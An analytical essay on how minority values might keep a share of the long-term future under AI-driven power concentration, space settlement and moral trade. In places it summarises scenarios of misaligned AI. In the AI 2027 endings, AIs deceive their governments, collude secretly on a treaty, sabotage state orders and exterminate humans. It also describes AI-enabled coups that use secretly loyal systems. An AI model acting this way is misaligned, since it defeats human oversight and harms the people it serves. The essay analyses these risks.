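An economic lead is usually temporary, because others catch up once the leader has discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Davidson points out that territory in space could change this. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output because it has better technology. If it takes 90 percent of the solar system's resources during that lead, it keeps them after others catch up.

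In this example the country takes only its proportional share, so expanding into space makes an existing imbalance permanent without increasing it. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system. Other countries would have good reason to stop it, since they could foresee becoming irrelevant. But the leading country might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their territory on Earth, or reach the best sites before they could react.

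Whether a gradual transition can also close the chance probably depends on how countries establish ownership of star systems. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it has no procedure for dividing up star systems. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes several possibilities. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins could hold them indefinitely. If a world body auctions them, the richest groups at the time get the most. If it divides them by some principle of fairness, the principle might be misguided, and the result would be just as hard to reverse.

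If stars were auctioned, a 60:40 division of wealth would produce roughly a 60:40 division of stars, but if they went to whoever arrived first, a tiny lead could win all of them. If two powers launch probes at the same speed from the same place, the one that launches a week earlier reaches every star a week earlier. A later power can still win most of the stars if its probes are faster. If one power launches at 98 percent of the speed of light and a rival launches a year later at 99 percent, the rival's probes overtake the others after about 97 light-years. Nearly all the stars in the Milky Way are further away than that, so the first power would win only the nearby ones. Once probes are about as fast as physics allows, a later power can no longer overtake, and the first to launch wins nearly everything in its path.

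MacAskill suggests that a small spacecraft could carry an AI system and tiny robots to another star system, where they would build an industrial base and then a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The first allocation of star systems could therefore be over long before anyone lived in them. A gradual transition helps minorities only if countries agree on a rule for dividing the systems before the launches begin. A small community would gain far more from a rule that reserved one system in a million for it than from the right to join a race to claim systems.

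### Permanence without a single ruler

Even if no power ever dominates, each could still make its own arrangements permanent. MacAskill describes how a government might do this with a constitution. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and gives that system authority over the AI that runs the police and the army. It stores copies of the original system in many places and, whenever a dispute arises, reloads one and asks it for a ruling, as if the Supreme Court could still consult Madison and Hamilton.

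In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine whether such an institution could stay the same. They are confident that its values could be stored intact, because software can detect and correct copying errors and no local disaster could destroy every copy. They are less sure that AI systems would keep acting on those values as they learned new things. An institution could reset its systems often, let many copies vote, or refuse to consider arguments that might change its mind. They think it more likely than not that such methods could prevent almost all drift. If the institution faced no strong rivals, they think it could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions unless it met an alien civilisation.

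Two powers that relied on AI to enforce a treaty could make it permanent in the same way. A religious community's prospects would then depend heavily on whether it had secured a guarantee in the text.

The technology for permanent institutions could arrive early in a gradual transition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their argument on AI at about human level, and they suspect that weaker systems might be enough. Such institutions could therefore become possible years before superintelligence, though probably not immediately after AI reaches human level.

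Death has so far limited how long anyone can control a society. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Longer life alone might not extend a dictator's rule by much. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons. Stalin's copies would also protect him from many of those other threats, since they would have little cause to overthrow him.

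Rulers could also design the people and AI systems that come after them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then need no secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of him. A free society that designed its children to agree with their parents might also stop making moral progress, if that progress depends partly on new generations disagreeing with old ones. People might also make their own beliefs permanent, as a zealot might choose unshakeable faith. A minority that hoped to persuade the majority over time would lose its best chance, though it could use the same methods to keep its own children from leaving.

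Lock-in can also happen gradually, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity." A government that can secure itself for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. After ten such steps it would have lasted more than 10,000 years. To last indefinitely, though, it must also use each period to make the next one safer. If its chance of losing power stays at 10 percent per period, it has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, and eventually it will fall. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent.

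Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a reason why governments might take the first step even without grand ambitions. If AI speeds up politics and technology, a person could live through centuries' worth of upheaval, and leaders who wanted to stay safe for a single lifetime would have to make society much more stable than it is now. Once they had done that, extending the stability would take little more effort. Permanent arrangements also become more likely over time. If society had a 1 percent chance each year of settling permanently into some arrangement, the chance that it had done so would be 63 percent after a century and nearly 100 percent after a thousand years. A gradual transition would slow this process but not necessarily stop it.

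MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, and losing a third of it narrows the typical spread of outcomes by only about 18 percent. He uses the figure to argue that lasting influence is possible soon, but it also means he expects most of the uncertainty to remain after this century. The estimate is a personal judgement and covers everything that makes a future good or bad, so it gives little direct evidence about who will hold which share.

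### Losing leverage without losing a contest

A minority with no army still has some power in an ordinary economy, because other people need its members' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take this power from almost everyone, even if AI improves slowly and no system ever tries to seize control.

About 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies serve people largely because people earn money and spend it. States also need their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence is much of the reason governments educate their people and let them vote. They contrast this with oil states, whose governments live on oil revenue, need less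 from their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes on AI companies and police its streets with machines. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret the laws, and the government could prevent protests that it predicted. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could not rely on the economy, culture or the state to correct problems in the other two. Companies that gained from replacing workers would spend some of their profits on persuading voters and officials to allow it. Companies and countries that held back would lose ground to competitors.

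They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. They compare the relative kind to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and have wider networks than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. A minority with satiable values might accept that outcome, while one with linear values would regard it as a nearly total loss.

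*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main reply, accepts that people will stop earning wages but calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated," because some people will still own capital that brings them a large income. This seems right as an objection to the claim that humans as a whole would lose control of the economy. It is much less reassuring about how the future is divided, because the reply expects only a small fraction of people to own that capital. A community that lives on wages would lose its leverage even if the new owners were people rather than machines.

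Critics also argue that anyone with a trustworthy AI adviser could ask whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. That depends on people having such advisers while they still have the power to reject anything. Defenders of the original argument answer that formal control can outlast real control, as it did for the British monarch, in whose name the government still acts. The example of oil states is also mixed. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Guarantees won while governments still need people may therefore last after that need ends, which would make the years before AI replaces most workers especially valuable to minorities.

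Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that pushes society towards catastrophe but no serious opposition to it, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Strikes, new political parties or bans could preserve a minority's chance for much longer than we would expect from the economics alone.

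Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that people might notice the danger and still fail to coordinate, since each company and country would gain by continuing. But Jedlička's point also gives reason to doubt that gradual technology produces gradual politics. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and people who expect to lose their influence might likewise act early. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that the approach of advanced AI causes before the AI arrives. Governments that feared such a change might seize emergency powers, and owners might rush to secure their claims while the law still protected them. A minority could then lose its chance within months, even though the technical transition was slow.

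## Would a single winner end every chance of a division?

Suppose one power wins outright, whether the transition took months or decades, and nobody can contest its decisions. The winner would have the whole universe at its disposal and might well give some of it to other value systems. Contrary to the simple thesis, then, those value systems would not necessarily have lost their chance.

### What a gift costs the winner

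In Forethought's model with logarithmic utility, winning the whole universe, or 10,000 units, has a utility of 4, and losing has a utility of 0. A winner that gives away half keeps 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7, so it loses only about 0.3. The table shows how much utility the winner loses by making gifts of different sizes, as a percentage of the difference between winning everything and losing.

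| Share given away | Winner that wants only 10 units | Logarithmic winner | Linear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 99% | 0% | 50% | 99% |

A low price isn't a reason to give, so the winner must also care a little about whoever receives the gift. Suppose a logarithmic winner gives the religious community's utility, also logarithmic, a weight $w$ relative to its own. It chooses the gift $g$ that maximises

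$$\log_{10}(10{,}000 - g) + w \log_{10} g,$$

which is $g = 10{,}000\,w/(1+w)$. If $w$ is one hundredth, the community gets 99 units. If $w$ is one millionth, it gets about a millionth of everything, which is still more than enough for it. The winner doesn't have to be kind, as long as it isn't completely indifferent.

A linear winner is less generous. If everything is again worth 4 to it and $w$ is again one hundredth, it gives about 11 units instead of 99, and only because the first few units do the community so much good. If the minority's values are linear too, and a unit is worth as much to the minority as to the winner, then the winner gets only a hundredth as much from giving a unit away as from keeping it, so it gives nothing. Small gifts could save the religious community under many kinds of winner, but they offer almost nothing to people who want to fill galaxies with happy lives,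 unless the winner wants that too.

Most winners would probably have both kinds of wants, and *Convergence and Compromise* explains why the linear ones would take up most of their spending as they got richer. Suppose a winner gets $\log_{10} x$ from spending $x$ units on its own comfort and $y/1{,}000$ from spending $y$ units on something it wants without limit. The first unit of comfort is worth over 400 times as much as a unit of the other thing. Yet a winner with 10,000 units spends only 434 on comfort and 9,566 on the other thing. If the other thing is helping others, minorities do very well. But people can also want more galaxies as collectors want more stamps, or want more shrines to themselves than a rival has.

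The same argument gives minorities a reason to ask for a share early. People who are not yet rich mostly want things that soon satisfy them, so they might give up distant galaxies in return for very little. Once they have those things, any further resources go toward a desire that is never satisfied, so they lose more by giving some away.

The behaviour of today's rich modestly supports the pessimists. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires own about \$16 trillion, which would yield \$800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about \$50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is weak evidence about how a winner who could buy anything would behave. It also gives optimists some support, because 6 percent of the universe would be many times more than enough to satisfy every minority on Earth whose wants are limited.

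### Giving away the part that the winner wants least

A winner gives up even less by sharing if the two sides want different resources. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want a good future of a familiar kind, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. The same division could work if the utilitarians won. Billions of galaxies are in principle within reach, so a winner who values resources linearly would give up perhaps a billionth of the total by leaving this one alone.

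"Stratified utopia", an idea from October 2025, extends this to many layers. Life on Earth would stay recognisable, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out there would be people with greatly extended lives, then minds living in simulations, and in the most distant galaxies whatever the most exotic moral theories recommend. Suppose one side values all nearby resources at 100 points and all distant ones at 1, while the other side values them the opposite way. Each side gets 50.5 points if they split both kinds equally, but 100 if each takes the kind it prefers.

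The proponent of such a division considers it desirable but puts its likelihood at only about 5 percent. That figure comes from multiplying the chances that resources go to whoever values them most (75 percent), that ordinary and exotic values have similar weight when the division happens (50 percent), that ordinary values stay focused on what is nearby (45 percent) and that the arrangement lasts (30 percent). One critic replied that a real war over the future would end with the winner taking everything and making that outcome permanent. The critic added that some ideals conflict wherever people pursue them. Someone who regards wild nature as a mass of suffering cannot be content while others preserve it, and two religions may claim the same holy site.

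The objection about war is strong, since a complete victory removes the similar weight that the proposal assumes rival values have. A victor that cared only about the total might still leave Earth and the solar system to others, but only later. They are a tiny part of the stock of resources, but any expansion has to start there, so the victor would want them first.

### Would a winner stop to think?

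A winner might also leave most of the universe unallocated. Ord and MacAskill have both argued for a long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries or longer in which humanity, once safe from extinction, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. A single winner could wait more easily than several rivals could, because nobody else would be launching probes in the meantime. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI similarly prefers a slow, safe path to power, because starting to expand into space a few years later would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it can eventually reach.

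While the winner reflects, a minority keeps some chance of persuading it. The size of that chance depends on whether reflection brings people's values closer together, and *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that it does. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close after walking ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may only show that they haven't reflected enough to diverge. If there are no objective moral facts, reflection can remove mistakes and contradictions and still leave open which experiences are best or how to weigh one good against another. Even if there are such facts, the winner might discover them and not be motivated to act on them.

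A ruler can also rig the process without meaning to. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and a dictator could do the same with AI systems. A similar worry appears in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where some people suggest asking a superintelligent system to guide humanity's choices and others object that it is persuasive enough to make those choices for them.

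Minorities with modest needs face a further danger. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, it is plausible that reflection with the help of superintelligence would make people much more likely to adopt linear values. A winner that would have given away a few star systems at the start might conclude, after a thousand years of thought, that every star should serve its theory of the good. The long reflection is therefore probably better for minorities who expect to persuade the winner than for those who only want to be left alone.

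### Who the winner is

Minorities would do best if the winner were an alliance of countries with different traditions and a shared way of making decisions. Its members have reason to fear each other, so they have a selfish interest in general rules that protect whoever is outvoted. An alliance can also pay for things its members want only mildly. Suppose 100 equal members each gain 0.02 units for every unit spent on protecting small cultures. None would pay alone, but together they gain 2 units for each one they spend. A dictator with the same tastes would gain only 0.02 and would therefore spend the money on something else. Forethought notes more generally that if many actors hold power and don't coordinate, they can underfund moral goods they all want. An alliance may do little for people outside it, though.

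A single constitutional state gives courts and votes to its own minorities but not to foreigners. Even for those minorities, the law may protect their property without protecting their way of life. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. A religious community in a similar position might keep its share of resources but lose the values it meant to use them for. A majority could also ban things that a minority values highly and the majority doesn't care about.

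A company that won would have duties only to its owners, and no court could enforce even those. Minorities would depend on its earlier promises. Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and that firms could commit in advance to sharing any profits above some enormous level. A company gives up little by making such a promise while it thinks that level is far away, but a company strong enough to rule the world could also ignore it.

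The worst human winner would probably be a small group that had seized a state. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how this could happen even in an established democracy. AI systems that surpass human experts in strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a ruler's orders. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to whoever arranged their training. Senior officials might also gain exclusive access to certain AI abilities. The paper identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

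Such a group has shown that it will break rules to avoid sharing power, and it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Forethought's paper on early agreements adds that subjects of a single autocrat would have nowhere else to go. A minority's prospects would depend on the preferences of a few people, and one of them may purge the rest. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. These measures have to be in place before a coup. *How to make the future better* gives similar priority to preventing autocracy, including keeping existing autocracies from dominating the world after the transition.

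If a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, took control, every human value system would be in the minority. By the arithmetic above, an AI that cared about people even a millionth as much as about its own goals might leave them a small but comfortable share of the universe, while one that didn't care at all would leave them nothing. A human coup could also end with a misaligned AI in control. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to check it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

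### Two endings

*AI 2027* has two endings that show how these possibilities might play out. It doesn't endorse many of the choices in either one, but both are detailed enough to test the argument.

In the racing ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. In 2029 they persuade their governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that will supposedly serve both countries. The treaty is a real compromise, but only between the two AIs' goals. Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until the remaining people get in its way, and in mid-2030 it kills them with biological weapons. It keeps scans of their brains for study or possible revival. Sparing the Earth would have left it with almost as many resources in the long run, but it gives no weight to people and wants the land immediately.

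In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the American government merges the leading AI companies and puts their systems under an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its AI, Safer-4, does what its overseers intend, unlike China's DeepCent-2. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that would give Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 cares so little about Earth that it will accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. Both sides then install chips that can run only a new AI built to enforce the treaty. Once most chips are of this kind, a country would have to defeat its own machines before it could attack the other.

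This deal is made before anyone has won, although it looks like a weaker party receiving a lasting share of the future from a stronger one. DeepCent-2 can still start a war when it makes its offer, and it receives its share in return for not starting one. The Chinese government also thinks it has a treaty, but gets nothing from it. In 2030 its own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, a bloodless coup follows, and countries join a world government under obvious American control. The scenario is therefore better evidence for bargaining early than for relying on a winner's generosity.

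What everyone else gets depends on the Oversight Committee. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, but the text leaves the second ending open. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress. If the committee were split, neither side could use the AIs against Congress, which could then claim control of them. A larger body is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, so power might keep spreading until it returned to the public. Other members might want to rule, or might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes if they gave up control. Their AI might also offer them a safe, bloodless way to stay in charge while appearing democratic.

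### Gifts that the winner can take back

A winner that grants a share can later withdraw it, because nobody is left to make it keep its word. The danger is probably less that the winner is greedy than that a later ruler comes to disapprove of how the minority lives, or that a new faction wants to show its strength. A winner whose utility is logarithmic in resources would improve its position by only a ten-millionth if it took back a millionth of the universe.

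If the technology works, the winner could bind itself by using AI systems that enforce a grant to others even against its own later orders. The grant would then be close to a right rather than a favour. But the winner would give up its freedom to change its mind, which is the whole purpose of the long reflection. It could avoid most of this conflict by guaranteeing others a small share at once and reflecting on what to do with the rest. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that satisfying many easily satisfied views would take a very small share of cosmic resources, and recommends aiming to do so.

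Rivals could also make the enforcer of their division the single power. A reader commenting on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a treaty under which Consensus-1 rules the Earth and limits one AI to 25 percent of the resources in space and another to 50 percent. Markets and other human institutions distribute the rest, and robotic police protect everyone's property. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposed that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence aligned to "the good." Both worlds would be unipolar but divided. However, rivals would have to agree on the enforcer while each still had something to bargain with.

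A winner in full control has no selfish reason to limit its own power, but the members of a divided committee do, because each might be the next to lose a power struggle. In *AI 2027*, the committee lets every member see the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can get its help in plotting against the others. Rules made for that reason could also protect outsiders if they found allies on the committee. They would have to do so quickly, because *AI 2027* suggests that the main struggle would most likely be over in 2028, and that by 2030 the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody outside could tell.

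## Do several rival powers give minority values repeated chances?

Under a single ruler, a minority that fails to persuade that ruler has nobody else to ask. If several powers come through the transition, the minority can approach each of them, and try again when their governments change. How much this helps depends on what the minority has to begin with.

Some minorities control a power of their own, such as a small country with a chip industry or a few nuclear weapons. They can't win control of the future, but they can sign treaties and refuse to cooperate. Other minorities live inside a larger power and have votes or wealth there, as the religious community from the opening example would if its members were American citizens. Others have no representation anywhere, such as people not yet born, animals, and AI systems that might have interests of their own.

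Unrepresented beings can't win better treatment the way many people have. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that societies came to treat many groups less cruelly because members of those groups protested, went on strike and won others over. Chickens can do none of this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. A company could also design digital minds that never complain about their work, even if it were bad for them.

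### What can a third party demand?

In Forethought's model of the United States and China, either side can refuse a deal and race instead, so each can demand at least its certainty equivalent. If the religious community joined the talks as a third party with no chance of winning the race, it would get the loser's 1 unit whoever won, so its certainty equivalent would be $10^{4 \times 0} = 1$. It could not threaten the two powers, because they would lose nothing if it walked out. They could divide the other 9,999 of the 10,000 units between themselves and leave it no worse off than a race would.

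A small chance of winning would hardly improve a third party's position. With a 5 percent chance, it would accept anything above 1.6 units, and with a 10 percent chance, anything above 2.5. How much more it gets depends mostly on what the two powers want for it.

The ability to tip the balance is worth far more. Suppose the two powers are evenly matched and a small country's help would raise the American chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. With logarithmic utility, the United States could promise that country up to 57 percent of its winnings and be no worse off than without the help. With linear utility, it could promise about 9 percent. The small country can bargain for less if another country can offer the same help, and it also has to believe that the United States will keep its promise after winning.

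*Tom Davidson's Shortform* advises democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to use leverage of this kind. Davidson thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, that the United States might then produce about 99 percent of world output, and that these middle powers will by default be left far behind. But the United States needs their help to beat China, and nobody yet knows which country will develop superintelligence first. Once everyone knows, the middle powers will have much less leverage.

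In a parliament, the same leverage can last for years. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes how a small single-issue party that holds the balance of power supports several of the government's bills in return for the policy it cares about most. The party gets another chance to bargain at every close vote. Small countries would be in a similar position if two great powers stayed evenly matched for decades, whereas a race that one side wins might give them only one chance.

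### Finding a sponsor

A minority that can't tip the balance needs a power that wants to protect it. Suppose each power has an independent 20 percent chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of $n$ powers does is $1 - 0.8^n$, which rises from 20 percent with one power to 67 percent with five.

Several powers may, however, give less in total than one would. In the previous section's example, a single winner that gave the community's utility a hundredth of the weight of its own would hand over 99 of 10,000 units. If $n$ equal powers each give the community's utility that same weight, $w$, and don't coordinate, each relies partly on the others to give, and the total falls to $10{,}000\,w/(n+w)$.

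| Number of powers | Chance of at least one sponsor | Total gift if all are mildly sympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99 units |
| 2 | 36% | 50 units |
| 5 | 67% | 20 units |

For a community with modest wants, the higher chance of finding a sponsor matters much more than the smaller gift, since 20 units is far more than it needs. A minority with linear values might prefer a single sympathetic ruler.

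The powers' attitudes are unlikely to be independent, because the powers may copy one another's laws or rely on AI advisers trained on much the same data. If there were an even chance that all five would make the same choice, the community's chance of a sponsor would drop from 67 to about 44 percent.

A minority sponsored by a rival power may have to move to that power's territory. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants limited rights, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked it. He forbade them to leave, but well over 100,000 did. Brandenburg offered them land and tax relief, partly because it was short of skilled workers. A state whose economy ran on AI would not need the refugees' skills, so it would have less reason to make such an offer, though it might still want their money or a chance to embarrass a rival.

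### Trading across moral views

Minorities can also protect what they value through trade. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. She roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience. The animals own nothing and can't bargain, but they benefit because Victoria bargains for them.

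Even opponents can trade. Ord imagines that Rebecca plans to give \$1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, while Christopher plans to give the same amount to one for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the gifts cancel out. Both would rather the whole \$2,000 went to Oxfam, which fights poverty.

Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the idea to a contest over the future between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Each side has an even chance of winning the race to advanced AI and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists value least, such as many insects, while keeping some copies of everything and adding robot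 animals. If each side values this compromise at 60, both gain 10.

Tomasik admits that what each side gets from such bargains depends on its power. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, they would refuse anything worth less than 80 to them. He also warns small movements that expect to grow against selling too early. He compares them to start-ups, though one of his examples suggests the opposite. Groupon refused Google's \$5.75 billion offer to buy it in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later. A world with several lasting powers would at least give a growing movement the option to wait.

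Trade helps minorities most when they want things that hardly anyone else does. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could end up with most of the coins, because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds and improving it were cheap, a small group that did care could pay for it.

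Differences of this kind would survive even in a very advanced society. Some groups would want resources near home or soon, while others would accept distant ones or wait. Two groups might also agree on a use that satisfies both. If one cared only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who had both. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *Convergence and Compromise* with MacAskill, suggests in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that trade could work well for people who only need their own neighbourhood to be right and the rest of the universe to be free of horrors, and for people whose wants others could satisfy by giving up little.

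It works much less well between people with linear values, because each wants to use every resource in one particular way. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people with similar views may have less to trade than people with different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and nobody can serve both at once. Either could strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

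Trade would therefore add little to the resources such people start with. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 in 1,000 people had altruistic values, they would make up roughly 1 in 100 of the people with approximately linear values of any kind. If power were spread evenly, the altruists would direct about 1 percent of what that group controlled.

### Trust and threats

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria has to know that Paul has given up meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts, annual checks or money held by a third party can help, and advanced AI might make such contracts almost unbreakable. She also has to know that Paul wouldn't have done so anyway. This is counterfactual trust, and no contract can provide it, since even Paul may not know what he would have done.

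A dishonest trader can exploit this gap. Ord considers someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that such people could make moral trade harmful overall, because buyers would stop making offers if they expected that.

But a buyer can't escape a threat by refusing to trade. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a lot. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If he refuses, the animals suffer, although they had no say.

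Even rare threats could do enormous damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of resources spent on causing harm does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If powers spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm slightly outweighs the good done by the other 99 percent. More powers also mean more possible extortionists. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of carrying out a serious threat, the chance that at least one of five does is 23 percent.

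Decent groups may lose even if nobody carries out a threat, because they give in to threats and are less willing to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely. There is little public work on it, because writing about threats can make them more likely.

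In September 2026, Forethought returned to disorder in space with *A nightwatchman on every probe*, about using superintelligent surveillance to prevent "galactic anarchy". Such surveillance could stop some threats, but it would also help a majority enforce its bans everywhere.

### What majorities and great powers can take away

Majorities can ban what minorities value most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such bans to today's drug laws. Most rich countries have made MDMA and psychedelic drugs illegal, and someone who thinks only pleasure matters might say these laws ban the best goods money can buy.

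Having several powers should give a minority some protection against this, since it needs only one that allows what it wants. But rivals can agree on prohibitions. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1971 United Nations convention that restricts psychedelics, when they agreed on little else. A government loses almost nothing by banning something if few of its citizens object, so the last power that allows what a minority wants can agree to ban it during a negotiation about something else.

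Great powers can also take what a small country already has. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, yet between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves. Each took part of it to keep up with the others, so their rivalry hastened the division. Poland became independent again in 1918, after all three empires had collapsed. If governments used AI to make themselves permanent, a country they had divided might never get such a second chance.

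Space may tempt the great powers in a similar way, because most of it belongs to nobody. Forethought's podcast has discussed the advantages of moving first, which include scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn by trial and error, and materials that nobody has to launch from Earth. It suggests that these advantages could shape a bargain between the United States and China even without a space race. Two powers that expected to claim most of the solar system would have a strong reason to divide it between themselves.

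Moorhouse thinks expansion into space could take decades rather than centuries or millennia. He doesn't expect binding space treaties to hold, though he sees other policy options. If he is right, minorities should not rely on a promise to keep some territory free for later claimants, and unclaimed resources within easy reach could run out within a lifetime.

Distance then makes new bargains harder. Tomasik considers a parliament for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent as radio signals from its edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and their decisions would take as long to get back. By comparison, negotiation on Earth is fast and easy to check.

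### Would competition leave recognisable values?

Even a friendly sponsor might change under pressure from its rivals. Leisure, beauty and care for the weak use resources that a government could spend on growth or weapons. If every power gives up a little of each to compete, they may all end up with economies that serve nobody's idea of a good life. AI workers might not be conscious if consciousness made them less efficient.

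One reply, which researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, is that a power with good values can copy its ruthless rivals' strategies, collect as many resources and use them differently at the end. The assumption also suggests that many harmful races have a remedy, since rivals who would all rather spend less on weapons can gain by agreeing to do so.

The assumption can fail if some values are themselves a handicap. A power may refuse to lie, insist on protecting fragile human bodies, or want to reflect before it settles a galaxy. It may also take longer to make sure that its AI successors share its values, while a power that is happy with any successor goes ahead. The hardest rival would be one that wanted expansion for its own sake and burned through resources to get it. Agreements work when both sides dislike the race, but such a rival would like the race and so have less reason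 to agree to limit it.

The handicap could be small for a long time. Suppose two powers start at the same size. One reinvests all its income and grows by 30 percent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its income on things its people enjoy and grows by 27 percent. The first is twice as large after 30 years and ten times as large after a century. The slower power can keep what it has if the powers have divided all the resources by then and their shares are easy to defend, but it probably can't if growth and conquest continue.

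A more hopeful argument from biology is that competition can preserve variety. Thousands of plankton species coexist in the oceans, though they compete fiercely in what looks like uniform water. As a species becomes common, others do better by feeding on it or exploiting its weaknesses. Competition also produced much of what people value in one another. Groups whose members helped each other and punished cheats did better than loners, so friendship, loyalty and anger at injustice may have spread. Competing AI systems might develop similar habits for the same reasons. They might even cooperate better than people do, since they could remember every past dealing and perhaps inspect each other's reasoning.

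This kind of cooperation depends on agents having roughly equal power, meeting repeatedly and remembering who cheated. It gives strong parties reasons to treat each other well, but far less reason to care about those who can neither help nor harm them, such as a community with no computer chips or nearly all animals. The biological evidence is also weaker than it looks, because competition has preserved diversity while wiping out more than 99 percent of the species that have ever lived. Similarly, a future with many value systems might include none of today's minority values.

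The number of powers may also fall. Large empires have had trouble with disloyal generals and with officials who kept the taxes they collected. An AI that could send out copies of itself might have neither problem, and could absorb its neighbours until only one power was left. A strong enough joint authority could prevent this and restrain the rival that loves expansion, but then the minority would again depend on one ruler.

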